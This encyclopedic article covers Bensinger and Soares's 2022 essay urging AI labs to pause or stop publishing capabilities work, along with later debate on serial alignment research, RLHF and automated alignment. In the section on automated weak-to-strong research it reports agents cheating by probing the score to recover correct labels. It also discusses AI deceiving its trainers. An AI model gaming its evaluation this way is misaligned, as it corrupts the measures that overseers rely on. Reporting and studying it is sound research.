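# Bensinger and Soares on limiting capabilities work and publication at AGI organizations

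## The post and what it asked of AI companies

"Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work" is an essay by Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They published it on 7 December 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum where people worried about AI have long gathered, and on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In it they ask the leading AI companies to pause research that makes AI more capable or, failing that, to stop publishing it.

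Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Capabilities work is research that advances what the best AI systems can do. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that this doesn't include learning how existing methods work, and guessed that most alignment researchers would also exempt a startup that sells products built on existing models. A timeline is the time left until someone builds AGI.

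Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, was among the first people to write about alignment at length. Soares joined MIRI from Google, where he was a software engineer, and wrote most of MIRI's early technical agenda, according to its *Our Team* page. In June 2015 he announced that he had taken over as executive director, the position he held when the essay appeared. MIRI's *Team* page now lists him as president and Bensinger under communications.

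### How the essay came about

The post came about because Yudkowsky wanted MIRI to compliment OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its alignment plan. Three OpenAI researchers, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, had set out the plan in *Our approach to alignment research* in August 2022. They would train AI systems on human feedback, then train systems to help people judge work too difficult to judge unaided, and finally train systems to do alignment research themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares did not believe in this use of AI to align AI, but they were glad that OpenAI had a plan and had made it public.

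Bensinger wrote up the praise in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, which he and Yudkowsky posted on 1 December 2022, according to GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of LessWrong. The post challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own alignment plans, with the sensitive parts blurred. Bensinger argued that a written plan forces a project to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where outsiders can criticize them and its members can notice when one has failed. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed that individuals at each company had plans but that the company had not settled on one.

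MIRI had not checked this claim with the companies, and Bensinger admitted in a footnote that it might be wrong. On the EA Forum, a reader objected that emailing the labs would have taken little effort and might have corrected the record. The reply from MIRI's side was that people already criticize AI companies too rarely, and that a custom of clearing drafts first would make criticism rarer. This is a fair reason to publish opinions without permission, but a weaker reason to publish a guess about whether a document exists.

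Readers also asked what MIRI's own plan was. A staff member replied that MIRI had no organizational plan for solving alignment. It had concluded in late 2020 that its main research directions were moving too slowly, the staff member said, and was now funding any idea with "a tiny scrap of hope". The staff member argued that a plan is essential for a group trying to build AGI, but that MIRI was not trying to build it. Another commenter asked who at OpenAI supported the plan that MIRI was praising, and suspected that it was only the alignment team's plan and did not bind the people doing capabilities work. The page names three researchers but does not make clear who else at OpenAI supports the plan.

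AI companies did later describe plans. A later comment under the challenge collects statements from DeepMind and Anthropic, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out an approach for Google DeepMind. OpenAI's plan led to a team called Superalignment. In July 2023, Leike said on *24* (2023), an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, that the team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, with 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

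Bensinger did not want to offer the compliment on its own. Earlier in 2022, someone had asked Soares whether he shared Yudkowsky's low opinion of OpenAI, and Bensinger had Soares's notes on that question and on the other companies. Soares had no time to write them up himself, so Bensinger paraphrased them in the essay of 7 December and warned that the thoughts in it were informal and disorganized.

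### A pause or, failing that, silence

What Soares would like best is for the whole world to take a break from work that might bring AGI closer, until people understand alignment better. Bensinger says at once that this option is not available. (MIRI's leaders later campaigned for an international halt.)

The post therefore asks OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, FAIR (Meta's AI laboratory) and Google Brain (then a Google AI laboratory separate from DeepMind) to each pause capabilities work, even if the others carry on. Soares reasons that if each advance brings AGI a little closer, then each advance that somebody forgoes gives everyone else a little more time, even without a treaty.

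Bensinger asks organizations that will not pause capabilities work to at least publish nothing about it, not even that a result is possible. He grants that results leak, so secret work still shortens timelines, but it may shorten them much less. Ideally, in his view, the field would publish almost no capabilities research, but an organization that publishes somewhat less does some good even if its rivals publish everything. MIRI had already adopted a nondisclosure policy for its own research in 2018.

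All of this rests on a belief that alignment needs years of sequential thinking more than it needs stronger AI to experiment on. Soares grants that having an AGI tomorrow would make many experiments easier, but he says the technology would spread and somebody would accidentally destroy the world with it before anyone had time to learn enough.

Bensinger and Soares want AGI to be built eventually. MIRI's leadership thinks that a future without it would lose nearly all of its value, and Bensinger writes that a permanent ban would be unacceptable even if one were possible. Once people can be confident of a good outcome, he writes, the sooner AGI arrives the better. The "pause" is therefore meant to be temporary, but its length depends on progress in alignment, and nobody could say when that would come.

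### Better than the rest, and still harmful

Soares thought OpenAI took the danger of killing everyone about as seriously as DeepMind did, perhaps a little less seriously than Anthropic, and more seriously than most other big names. He liked much of OpenAI's charter, its public statement of principles, and took it as a better sign about the company's internal culture than Yudkowsky did. He suspected that OpenAI was much better than Google Brain and FAIR at keeping dangerous results private and preventing theft. Like DeepMind and Anthropic, it also had a much clearer alignment effort than those two, though he thought little "real" alignment work was being done anywhere. He also gave OpenAI credit for publishing its plan and because Sam Altman, its chief executive, and others there talked with their critics. He rated Anthropic slightly higher partly because it published less.

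Soares acknowledged that these were an outsider's impressions. He had closer social ties to OpenAI than to DeepMind and might have heard more about OpenAI's efforts for that reason. He also thought OpenAI had shown too little interest in the research of Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, two alignment researchers who had worked there. His other complaints were that Dario Amodei, who went on to lead Anthropic, had left and that OpenAI was making its alignment work depend on help from AI.

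Despite this credit, Soares thought that OpenAI affected the world almost entirely through its capabilities work and the sharing of that work, and that this effect was "robustly negative". He said the same of DeepMind, FAIR and Google Brain. In his view, good conduct on safety made a company better than its peers but did not come close to making up for the harm of having one more organization bring AGI nearer. Bensinger did not want anyone to read the compliments as encouragement to stay in the business or join it.

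Soares made this point with a phrase common at MIRI, that everyone is "on the floor of the logistic success curve". A logistic curve is S-shaped, so the same improvement adds very little to the chance of success at the bottom. For example, if the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−x), where x stands for how well a project is doing, then raising x from 0 to 1 lifts the chance from 50% to 73%, while raising it from −6 to −5 lifts it from about 0.2% to 0.7%. These numbers are only an illustration, and the essay does not estimate where any company stands. A reader who puts the companies halfway up the curve will value the differences between them much more highly than Soares did.

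### Operational adequacy

Soares gave a second reason for holding off, which was that none of these companies came close to "operational adequacy". The term comes from Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI released in May 2022. An AI researcher had asked him what a good AGI project would look like, since he kept complaining that there were none to join. He named six qualities and described levels of each, from "token" upwards. This is roughly what "adequate" means:

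| Dimension | An adequate project |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The whole chain of command, board included, knows how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may stand ready to erase the AI if it tries to release the code. |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees that results stay inside, and information goes only to those who need it. |
| Operational security | Even a major government could not quietly steal the code without unusual effort. Staff pass screening like that for a security clearance. |
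| Common good commitment | Leaders and staff have an explicit commitment to humanity's long-run values, and put not destroying humanity ahead of other good ideas. |
| Alignment mindset | The technical lead has invented deep alignment measures before and has nearly unlimited authority to impose new ones. |
| Resources | The project can get things done two years ahead of anyone else. |

The demands for secrecy follow from Yudkowsky's expectation that, for at least a year, the leading project would have an AGI that it could not yet align well enough to use for stopping other, more dangerous projects. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the AGI at full power and destroy the world. Even without the code, a rival who learned the key ideas might build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour. Because one leak is enough, he counts a merger of a tightly closed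 project with a looser one as a loose project.

In 2017 he thought OpenAI was further behind than DeepMind on several dimensions, although its safety research was better, and he put both "in the basement" on alignment mindset. He also wrote that bringing alignment mindset to a new project would, as things stood, essentially come down to trusting himself or Soares, with Christiano as a possible exception. He called the lack of instructions that anyone else could follow the real killer. This is a problem for the standard as well as for the companies, because outsiders can check whether a firm has hired guards and disconnected its servers, but nobody outside a very small circle could certify its alignment mindset, which he considered the hardest dimension.

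The sixth dimension fits awkwardly with a call to stop, because a project cannot be two years ahead of everyone without doing a great deal of capabilities work in secret. The two documents can be reconciled because Soares was objecting to such work by the organizations that existed then, given the state of the field.

Bensinger clarified this within days, after Zoe Williams, who wrote weekly summaries of both forums, posted a draft summary under the EA Forum version. She wrote that Soares thought a capabilities organization should stop even if it was doing well for its kind, and she applied this to OpenAI, DeepMind, FAIR and Google Brain. Bensinger replied that FAIR and Google Brain were not doing well for their kind, and that Soares did not think capabilities work was wrong for every possible organization in every context. It could be good in some contexts, but "it just isn't good right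 now". Williams changed her summary. The narrower claim is easier to defend, though it leaves open who decides when conditions have changed.

### Whether OpenAI got a fair hearing

On LessWrong, the first argument was about tone. One commenter welcomed the essay because it spread the blame. The commenter thought OpenAI did better than every major lab except probably Anthropic and DeepMind, both on safety and on keeping impressive results to itself, yet was criticized more than Google Brain, FAIR, or startups such as Adept and Cohere. The commenter attributed this to OpenAI working at the cutting edge, mixing socially with its critics, and talking about alignment in public, which made it "a heretic rather than an infidel".

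Another commenter took the same facts as reasons for more scrutiny, arguing that the company at the cutting edge matters most. The commenter said that people who know it socially are best placed to criticize it, and may owe the public that criticism if their association with it improves its reputation. The commenter pointed to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to effective altruism that had collapsed the month before. The commenter added that OpenAI seemed unwilling to discuss the weaknesses of its alignment work, and that it had departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements, so the alignment researchers who had left as a group could not explain why.

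The charge that OpenAI was silent about its weaknesses does not fit well with its August plan, which listed several limitations. The plan said that OpenAI was underinvested in interpretability (research into what happens inside a trained model) and that the least capable AI able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use. The complaint about the agreements was stronger. Commenters on an earlier LessWrong post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, had also worried that the agreements made former employees' silence less informative than it seemed. *OpenAI mojo*, a later commentary on gwern.net, reports that OpenAI could enforce such silence by threatening the vested shares of people who left, and that as of July 2025 it could still stop them from selling. Some sympathy for the company remained. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) asked for "less vilification of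 OpenAI" and credited the company's testimony to Congress with helping people face the risk.

Whether or not OpenAI was treated fairly, the more important question was what any such company should do next, and there were three positions on it. Soares and Bensinger wanted capabilities work to stop for now. A commenter on the EA Forum thought some of it was worth doing in private, because a researcher who better understands how to build intelligence has a better idea of what alignment must deal with, and can keep the discovery private. OpenAI intended to stay at the frontier because it believed that researchers learn which alignment methods work by trying them on highly capable systems. In his draft of a later statement, which Soares annotated in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Altman added that society neither can nor should stop AGI forever. Soares agreed with that passage,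 which is compatible with wanting a pause.

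## Does alignment research need more time or more capable AI?

Soares thought that alignment research was short of time and already had plenty of powerful AI to study. Rob Bensinger gave three reasons for this view in the December 2022 essay. Soares doubted that the capabilities work then under way would lead to a solution to alignment. Where it did help, he thought it helped with parallelizable research, which many people can divide among themselves. He thought the field was held back by serial research, whose steps must be done in order, so adding people does not speed it up much. He also thought researchers could start looking for a better approach without stronger AI, because they still had so much to learn about the systems they already had. He wanted them to experiment on those systems as well as theorize.

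In a footnote, Bensinger listed four claims that Soares held at the same time. Soares conceded that more capable AI would let researchers learn some new things about alignment, and that some of the work will have to wait for AGI because it will take trial and error with working AGI systems. But he thought that it can't all be trial and error, and that people can't improvise all of it after AGI arrives. He also thought that if people do solve alignment, it will probably be because they worked out at least one major thing that nobody yet knows and that doesn't depend on mainstream progress in AI.

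Soares thought so much must be ready beforehand partly because some errors would kill everyone, so researchers need to know in advance which ones those are. He also thought there might be a few years at most to act after AGI arrives. And he expected a "sharp left turn", a stage at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains and its earlier behaviour stops being a reliable guide. He hoped to reach that stage with a detailed plan and a dozen loose ends. Many of his opponents would accept that alignment needs some preparation and some experience with AGI. The claim that it also needs a missing idea that ordinary AI progress won't supply is much more contentious, and the footnote gives no argument for it.

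### A thousand years of work

Soares had earlier used a toy model to explain why he cared so much about serial research. In the model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900.) The other 100 form four pieces, each of which takes 25 consecutive years no matter how many people work on it. These can be done in parallel, so with enough people the whole project takes 25 years.

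If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. Now suppose that some capabilities work brings AGI two years closer but also completes all 900 person-years of the parallelizable research. AGI arrives after 24 years, when each of the four long pieces still needs one more year. The researchers fail even though 900 + 4 × 24 = 996 of the 1,000 person-years are done.

The example depends on AGI arriving close to the finishing date. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were ten years away, the long pieces would be far too late anyway. Since nobody knows how long alignment takes or when AGI will come, the harm from losing two years is the probability that alignment needs more than T − 2 years but no more than T, where T is the number of years until AGI. Soares said that his real picture was more complex than the toy model, but he did not estimate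 that probability.

A commenter on LessWrong asked him for numbers, and guessed that each doubling of the time between people understanding the basic shape of AGI and AI becoming strongly superintelligent was worth roughly 0.5 to 1% of the future. The commenter cared most about this interval. Some capabilities work might usefully lengthen it by keeping real systems close to the limit of what is technically possible. Someone replied that the interval was probably negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it was made of.

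The model also does not allow for partial success, and it assumes that neither stronger AI nor parallelizable research can shorten the long pieces. It also requires somebody to know which research is serial and which is parallelizable. One commenter objected that people may learn where to put their effort from the parallelizable research. For example, a small experiment could save serial time by showing that one of the 25-year pieces was a dead end. Another commenter asked whether building AGI has a serial part too. If it does, capabilities work that advances only the parallelizable part may hardly bring AGI closer, though the commenter suspected that Soares thought little serial work remained in building AGI.

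Soares believed, from history and his own experience, that some alignment work takes a long time and can't be sped up much by adding people. He thought general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each needed someone to go away and spend years rethinking the basic concepts, and that a field often needs a new generation before it can drop a bad framing. He had also tried and failed, in several ways, to get leading alignment researchers to "stack", so that four times as many would finish in a quarter of the time. Each new researcher set off in a new direction. He thought assistants and operational support might double one such person's speed, but if every direction took 30 years, recruiting more leaders would not finish the work much sooner.

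A commenter pointed out that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can speed up enormously when a country puts more people on it, as in wartime. The reply in the thread was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it, but that many engineers could help once somebody finds the right framework. That is a reasonable answer if the missing piece is a framework. But researchers who pursue different directions may have no way to find out which of them is right, and in that case better experiments might do more to bring them to agreement than another decade of thought.

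### What counts as safety work

Researchers sometimes defend a project by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares rejected this defence in most cases because such projects typically produce parallelizable alignment work, which many people can do at once, but use up time needed for serial work, which must be done in sequence. He put observing the behaviour of current models near the parallelizable end, along with having a large number of people study an AI's thinking using good tools for seeing inside it. He put work on what minds and optimization are at the serial end, and much of the rest in between.

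Soares imagined a conscientious capabilities researcher who promises to stop just before reaching AGI, expecting the best minds and plenty of money to turn to alignment then. He replied that this would supply many researcher-years but few calendar years. Other people would make the same discoveries, the key ideas would already be public or easy to steal, and excited people would talk themselves into carrying on. *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, an essay against leaving safety research until the end, also argues that hiring ten times as many people does not make conceptual research go ten times as fast.

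Soares was more favourable to some agent-foundations research, the theoretical study of goals, reasoning and optimization long associated with MIRI, even though it might also advance capabilities. He considered it much more serial than most alignment work. If it succeeded well enough to make AI more capable, he expected it to have taught people a lot about alignment too. He also thought that the people doing it were less likely to publish record-breaking results, and that mainstream AI researchers were less likely to pick up a leaked idea. These last two reasons depend on the field's habits and obscurity, which a real breakthrough could end. Soares noted that when unusual research does bring AGI closer, it tends to bring it much closer. He was pessimistic about agent foundations and did not want everyone to work on it.

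One reader on the EA Forum warned that arguments about which technology to develop first are so vague that people can reach whatever conclusion suits their own work. The reader agreed with Soares, but the warning also applies to MIRI's exemption.

Interpretability is harder to classify. One LessWrong commenter thought it mostly good, but worried that strong enough tools could reveal the beginnings of a general search process, which a company could then amplify. Bensinger's side pointed out that MIRI had generally supported interpretability. Another commenter, using Soares's toy model, argued that learning to interpret a new kind of network is partly serial work and sometimes requires a capable network to start from. For example, researchers can make sense of most filters in a large network trained on varied photographs, but not those in a small one trained on handwritten digits. On this view,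 the question is how much researchers learn from each increase in capability and how much time it takes away.

Soares had become more pessimistic about this by *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He expected the inside of a language model to be a mess, and thought that anyone who untangled it in order to aim the AI would also see how to make it work better, probably sooner, since they would find flaws in its architecture before flaws in its goals. He no longer thought it feasible to finish alignment before the capabilities arrived, barring a major theoretical breakthrough, so he preferred "stop entirely" to a pause for more alignment research.

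The same difficulty affects scalable oversight, the set of methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided. A commenter asked Soares which of these methods it would be good to get working, since several alignment plans need them and they also tend to make AI more useful. Soares's distinction doesn't settle this, because much of the work is parallelizable but a plan like OpenAI's requires it.

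### Training from human feedback

The most detailed arguments about this question concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train the model to give answers people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended his decision to do so in 2023.

Christiano thought simple RLHF would not be enough, because people cannot always tell whether an AI's action will have good consequences, and an AI might behave well until it has a chance to do serious harm. But he thought researchers needed to build the basic method before they could make much progress on its failures. They could then see which predicted problems occurred, and could reuse what they had built for more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He also thought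 most of the effective safety work would happen once AI was much closer to being dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of what Soares believed.

Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He expected that holding back RLHF would have helped little, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly.

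A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that ordinary training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well. He attributed ChatGPT's effect to a chat interface that anyone could use, released when few people had noticed how good the models had become, and he expected that they would have noticed anyway when GPT-4 was released. Both the few days and the $10 billion are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The critic was right, though, that a method for making AI do what people want also makes it easier to sell.

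Christiano conceded that most of RLHF's benefits would disappear if training on human judgements could never lead to a solution, but he didn't believe that was the case. He thought the existing arguments could make it plausible that an AI would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures, but could not justify 90% confidence, and that only experiments could settle the question. Soares doubted that training on human judgements would lead to a solution, so he didn't think RLHF was worth losing even a little time.

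### Theory with nothing to test it on

The main objection to waiting came from a commenter who liked the December essay but thought that little existing alignment work was serial. The commenter wrote that much of the conceptual work was confused because researchers had no real systems that showed planning or strategic awareness. Without such systems, it was very hard to tell progress from "compelling falsehoods". On this view, more time would produce more theories but no good way to choose among them.

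Another commenter took this as a criticism of the work people had done so far rather than of the work that was needed. Evan Hubinger's research on how a trained AI could end up pursuing a goal of its own was good conceptual work, and the first commenter agreed that it hadn't needed more advanced systems. The second commenter added that conceptual work is hard to divide because a lead researcher's intuitions are hard to pass on. They also said that researchers could test many ideas on small networks they already fully understand. This is a good answer for ideas that have a small-scale version, but it doesn't help much with behaviour that appears only in highly capable AI.

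A commenter called 307th went further and denied that there was separate alignment work to do first. 307th argued that asking how an AI will extend a concept to new cases means asking how it learns and what its architecture is, which are capabilities questions. The commenter compared alignment to the safety of nuclear fusion, which nobody can study apart from fusion itself, and doubted that MIRI could describe AI ten years ahead if it couldn't describe AI five years ahead. (307th also estimated that AGI would be delayed only slightly if worried researchers left the field.) A commenter on Soares's 2023 essay similarly argued that the Wright brothers solved steering only after long work on making their gliders fly well.

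Others replied to 307th that researchers can learn by reproducing existing results, seeing where they break and trying new ideas, and can keep quiet about any ideas that turn out to matter. This addresses the worry about ignorant theorists, but not the claim that the decisive facts are about systems nobody has built. By 2023, Soares had accepted much of the premise that alignment and capabilities go together, but he drew the opposite conclusion. His reason was that the Wrights could crash a glider and build another, whereas a new theory of an AI's mind would be tested on an AI able to take over the world, in conditions no laboratory had reproduced.

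307th also expected AGI to be a long way off, partly because ChatGPT was so disappointing. That forecast has held up poorly, and AI systems can now do some of the research.

### Using AI to align AI

If AI can do alignment research, the toy model may fail in a way its critics in 2022 hardly discussed. A serial step takes a year because a person needs a year to think it through. An AI that did the same thinking ten times as fast would finish a 25-year piece in two and a half years, without dividing it. More capable AI would then ease the shortage of serial research time that Soares described.

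Soares expected AI to become useful for capabilities research long before it became useful for alignment, and doubted that an AI able to solve alignment would want to help. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). But he agreed that some capabilities research is easier to automate, because researchers can often judge the results by whether a number goes up. He compared empirical alignment research to ordinary science, in which experiments expose many mistakes. People have to judge what he called conceptual research by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy, and they have a poor record of agreeing on such things.

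Carlsmith proposed automating the empirical part of alignment research first and using it to learn how far to trust AI with the rest. He was cautiously optimistic that this would not require a major conceptual advance that nobody could test. But he considered restraint on capabilities extremely important even if the plan works, because a frantic burst of automated alignment research during an explosion in AI capabilities would be very dangerous. So he agreed with Soares that time is valuable, but not that stronger AI is mainly a threat to it.

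The empirical part has gone well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine Claude agents at Anthropic the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgements to learn from, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. (One of the authors is Jan Leike, who had helped write OpenAI's 2022 plan.) They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

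(result − weak model's score) / (score with correct answers − weak model's score)

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 agent-hours of work that cost about $18,000.

The agents' methods worked less well outside the task on which they were developed. The researchers tried two methods on new datasets, and one worked on both mathematics and code, while the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the best methods on a production-scale Claude model, it produced no gain distinguishable from noise. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, for example by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to discover the correct labels. When the agents chose their own research directions, they soon converged on a few, and they did better when the researchers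 gave each a different starting point. Wen and colleagues concluded that AI could already do research on problems with gradable outcomes, and that the hard part was now designing good measures.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy. On deception, its methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison favored Claude, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing results. Claude's best methods also worked on tests it hadn't seen and on somewhat larger models. In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

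That last result is encouraging for the plan of using each AI to align a stronger one. But Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and its tests can only approximate real-world misalignment. The agents mostly refined methods that people had already published, and 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used the same known technique. Together, these results are strong evidence that AI can do much of what Soares called parallelizable work, but there is little evidence here about whether it can find the major missing idea that he thought alignment needed.

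In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) explain why success on gradable problems may not carry over to alignment research. They argue that even AI with no wish to sabotage the research could convince people that a dangerous successor was safe. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Separate findings may also share a hidden flaw. Suppose ten tests each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous AI. If the tests are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in a thousand, but if they depend on the same false assumption, the chance that all ten miss it could be as high as 50%.

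This argument partly supports both sides. Bowkis and colleagues agree with Soares that trial and error is unsafe here, because people might discover an error only after deploying the AI. But they also say that human researchers make undetected errors on the same tasks. Their example is physicists' belief in the aether, a supposed medium for light, which lasted until experiments and then relativity forced them to give it up. Twenty-five years of careful human thought could go wrong in the same way.

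An experiment could help settle the dispute. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI on research completed after its training cutoff, so that the testers have answers that weren't in its training data. Carlsmith suggests seeing whether physicists who don't know string theory can use AI to reproduce recent results in it. To test Soares's claim, researchers would have to choose a conceptual advance that took people years, vary the number of agents and the time they get, and ask judges who don't know the answer to pick it out from convincing wrong ones. If the agents reached the advance in weeks and the judges could recognize it, Soares's long pieces of research would no longer need decades. If more or faster agents made little difference, or the judges kept choosing the wrong theory, he would have a much better case that stronger AI cannot replace the missing time.

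## Does it help if one company or researcher stops?

Soares thought it would help for one company or researcher to stop, even if nobody else did, because each advance that someone decides not to pursue delays AGI a little, and small delays add up. The same reasoning counts against founding or joining another AI company, even one with careful staff.

Stopping may not help much, because somebody else may make the advance anyway. Soares conceded in an earlier footnote that mainstream research is less likely to change the date of AGI by much, because another researcher would probably have the same idea a few months or years later. If a rival would make an advance four months later, holding it back delays it by four months at most, unless the rival was relying on the first company's results. Soares also did not account for how rivals might react. They might take customers and staff from the company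 that stopped, or they might feel less pressure to hurry.

### If the worried researchers left

The commenter 307th, who doubted that alignment was separate from capabilities work, estimated how much AI would be delayed if worried researchers left capabilities work. In 307th's hypothetical, 20% of capabilities researchers are very worried about alignment, and they can switch to alignment work either now or when AI is further along. 307th guessed that switching now would slow the timeline by about 5 to 10%. The figure is lower than 20% because a field that loses a fifth of its people loses less than a fifth of its output, and because 307th thought that research drives only half of AI progress, with computing power driving the other half.

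In Soares's toy model, where the longest pieces of alignment research take 25 years, a 5 to 10% delay could determine whether that research is finished before AGI. If AGI is due in 24 years, the delay adds 1.2 to 2.4 years, so AGI arrives after 25.2 to 26.4 years and the researchers finish in time. (This calculation is only an illustration, and neither Soares nor 307th made it.) But the delay helps much less if alignment researchers need highly capable systems to study. If those systems appear three years before AGI, stretching the three years by 5 to 10% gives researchers about two to four more months with them. The rest of the delay falls in the earlier years, when they have little to work on.

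307th thought that leaving would do more harm than good because the researchers who stayed would be the ones who didn't care about the risk. By three years before AGI, alignment research would be further along, but capabilities researchers would have got used to ignoring it, and no sympathetic colleague would be around to tell them it was time to take it seriously. 307th most feared that someone at a leading laboratory would set an AI to improve itself without ever considering that this could go wrong.

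That fear looks misplaced now. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to build the next generation of AI across the industry, including at Anthropic, which he leads. He called this dangerous if left unchecked. The people doing this work have heard the warnings, and many believe them. Worried colleagues may have made the work more careful, but they have not kept the companies from doing it.

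307th argued that if OpenAI left the race, AGI would come later by a small but real amount, but if a bright doctoral student left, the change would be "about zero". A student who shied away from every idea for improving deep learning would also, in 307th's view, understand AI much less well. 307th constantly had such ideas and, on trying them, usually found that they failed or that somebody had already done them. A student who never tried them would think AGI was closer than it was, because they would never have seen their own ideas fail. 307th suggested that Yudkowsky spend six months trying to make an AI good at Atari games, but agreed that some people at OpenAI should turn to alignment, because they had the expertise and their capabilities work made a real difference.

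Another commenter replied that one person's expected effect on solving alignment is also about zero, so an effect can't be ignored just because it is small. People can still choose whether their effect helps or harms. 307th's own estimate supports this reply. If 2,000 researchers left a field of 10,000 and together delayed AGI by 1.2 to 2.4 years, each would account for roughly five to eleven hours of delay. That is a small result for a change of career, but the delay would apply to the whole world.

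The same commenter thought that students rarely face the choice. Most doctoral work in machine learning does not advance the frontier, and much of the language research done before GPT, which tuned small networks for particular tasks, soon became obsolete. Both thought that a student who found something worrying could choose not to publish it, but they disagreed about whether reproducing old results teaches as much as trying to beat them.

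### The case for staying at the frontier

A leading company has more to give up than a student does, and more effect on the date of AGI. The fullest defence of staying is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic wrote that a major reason it exists is that safety research needs to be done on frontier systems, the most capable ones. Some of the worst problems may arise only in AI that is close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including debate and Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from an AI that follows written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's performance changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only people working with them could produce compelling evidence of it.

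Anthropic admitted this kind of safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous AI. But it thought too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier. Altman made a similar case for OpenAI in early 2023, writing that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Soares replied that if capabilities work stopped that day, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to catch up on.

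Anthropic gives good reasons for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but these are weaker reasons for a safety-minded company to build the next one, since outsiders can study a model that somebody else has built. Amodei has promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. To justify building the next model, Anthropic would have to argue that nobody else would give such access, or that its conduct improves everyone else's.

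Andy Matuschak made much the same complaint in his notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*. He found no discussion of how Anthropic would affect other laboratories, or of the incentives to speed up that its founders, funders and staff would face.

In November 2026, Amodei answered the first of these complaints in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He described a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company makes its rivals more responsible. His example was hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He concluded that a company run this way could leave the world at less risk than if it had never existed, whereas Soares believed the opposite about every company he discussed.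 Amodei granted that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead "also accelerates the field".

### Anthropic's record

In 2022, a LessWrong commenter was sad to see Soares criticize Anthropic, having hoped it was the one AGI company serious about not advancing the public state of the art. Soares replied that Anthropic seemed to be doing the best at this, and that this reduced the damage, though he thought its staff struck the balance differently than he would.

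Anthropic had shown restraint that deserved praise at the time. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also generally didn't publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the chatbot boom by some months, but the delay could last only until a rival released something similar.

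*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the EA Forum, says that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. The post's author counts Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and later models as a departure from this, and complains that Anthropic never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. An impression is hard to check, and Anthropic's 2023 document promised only to be thoughtful about showing off new capabilities, but the change in the company's position is clear. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September 2026 that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", and in November the company released Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model.

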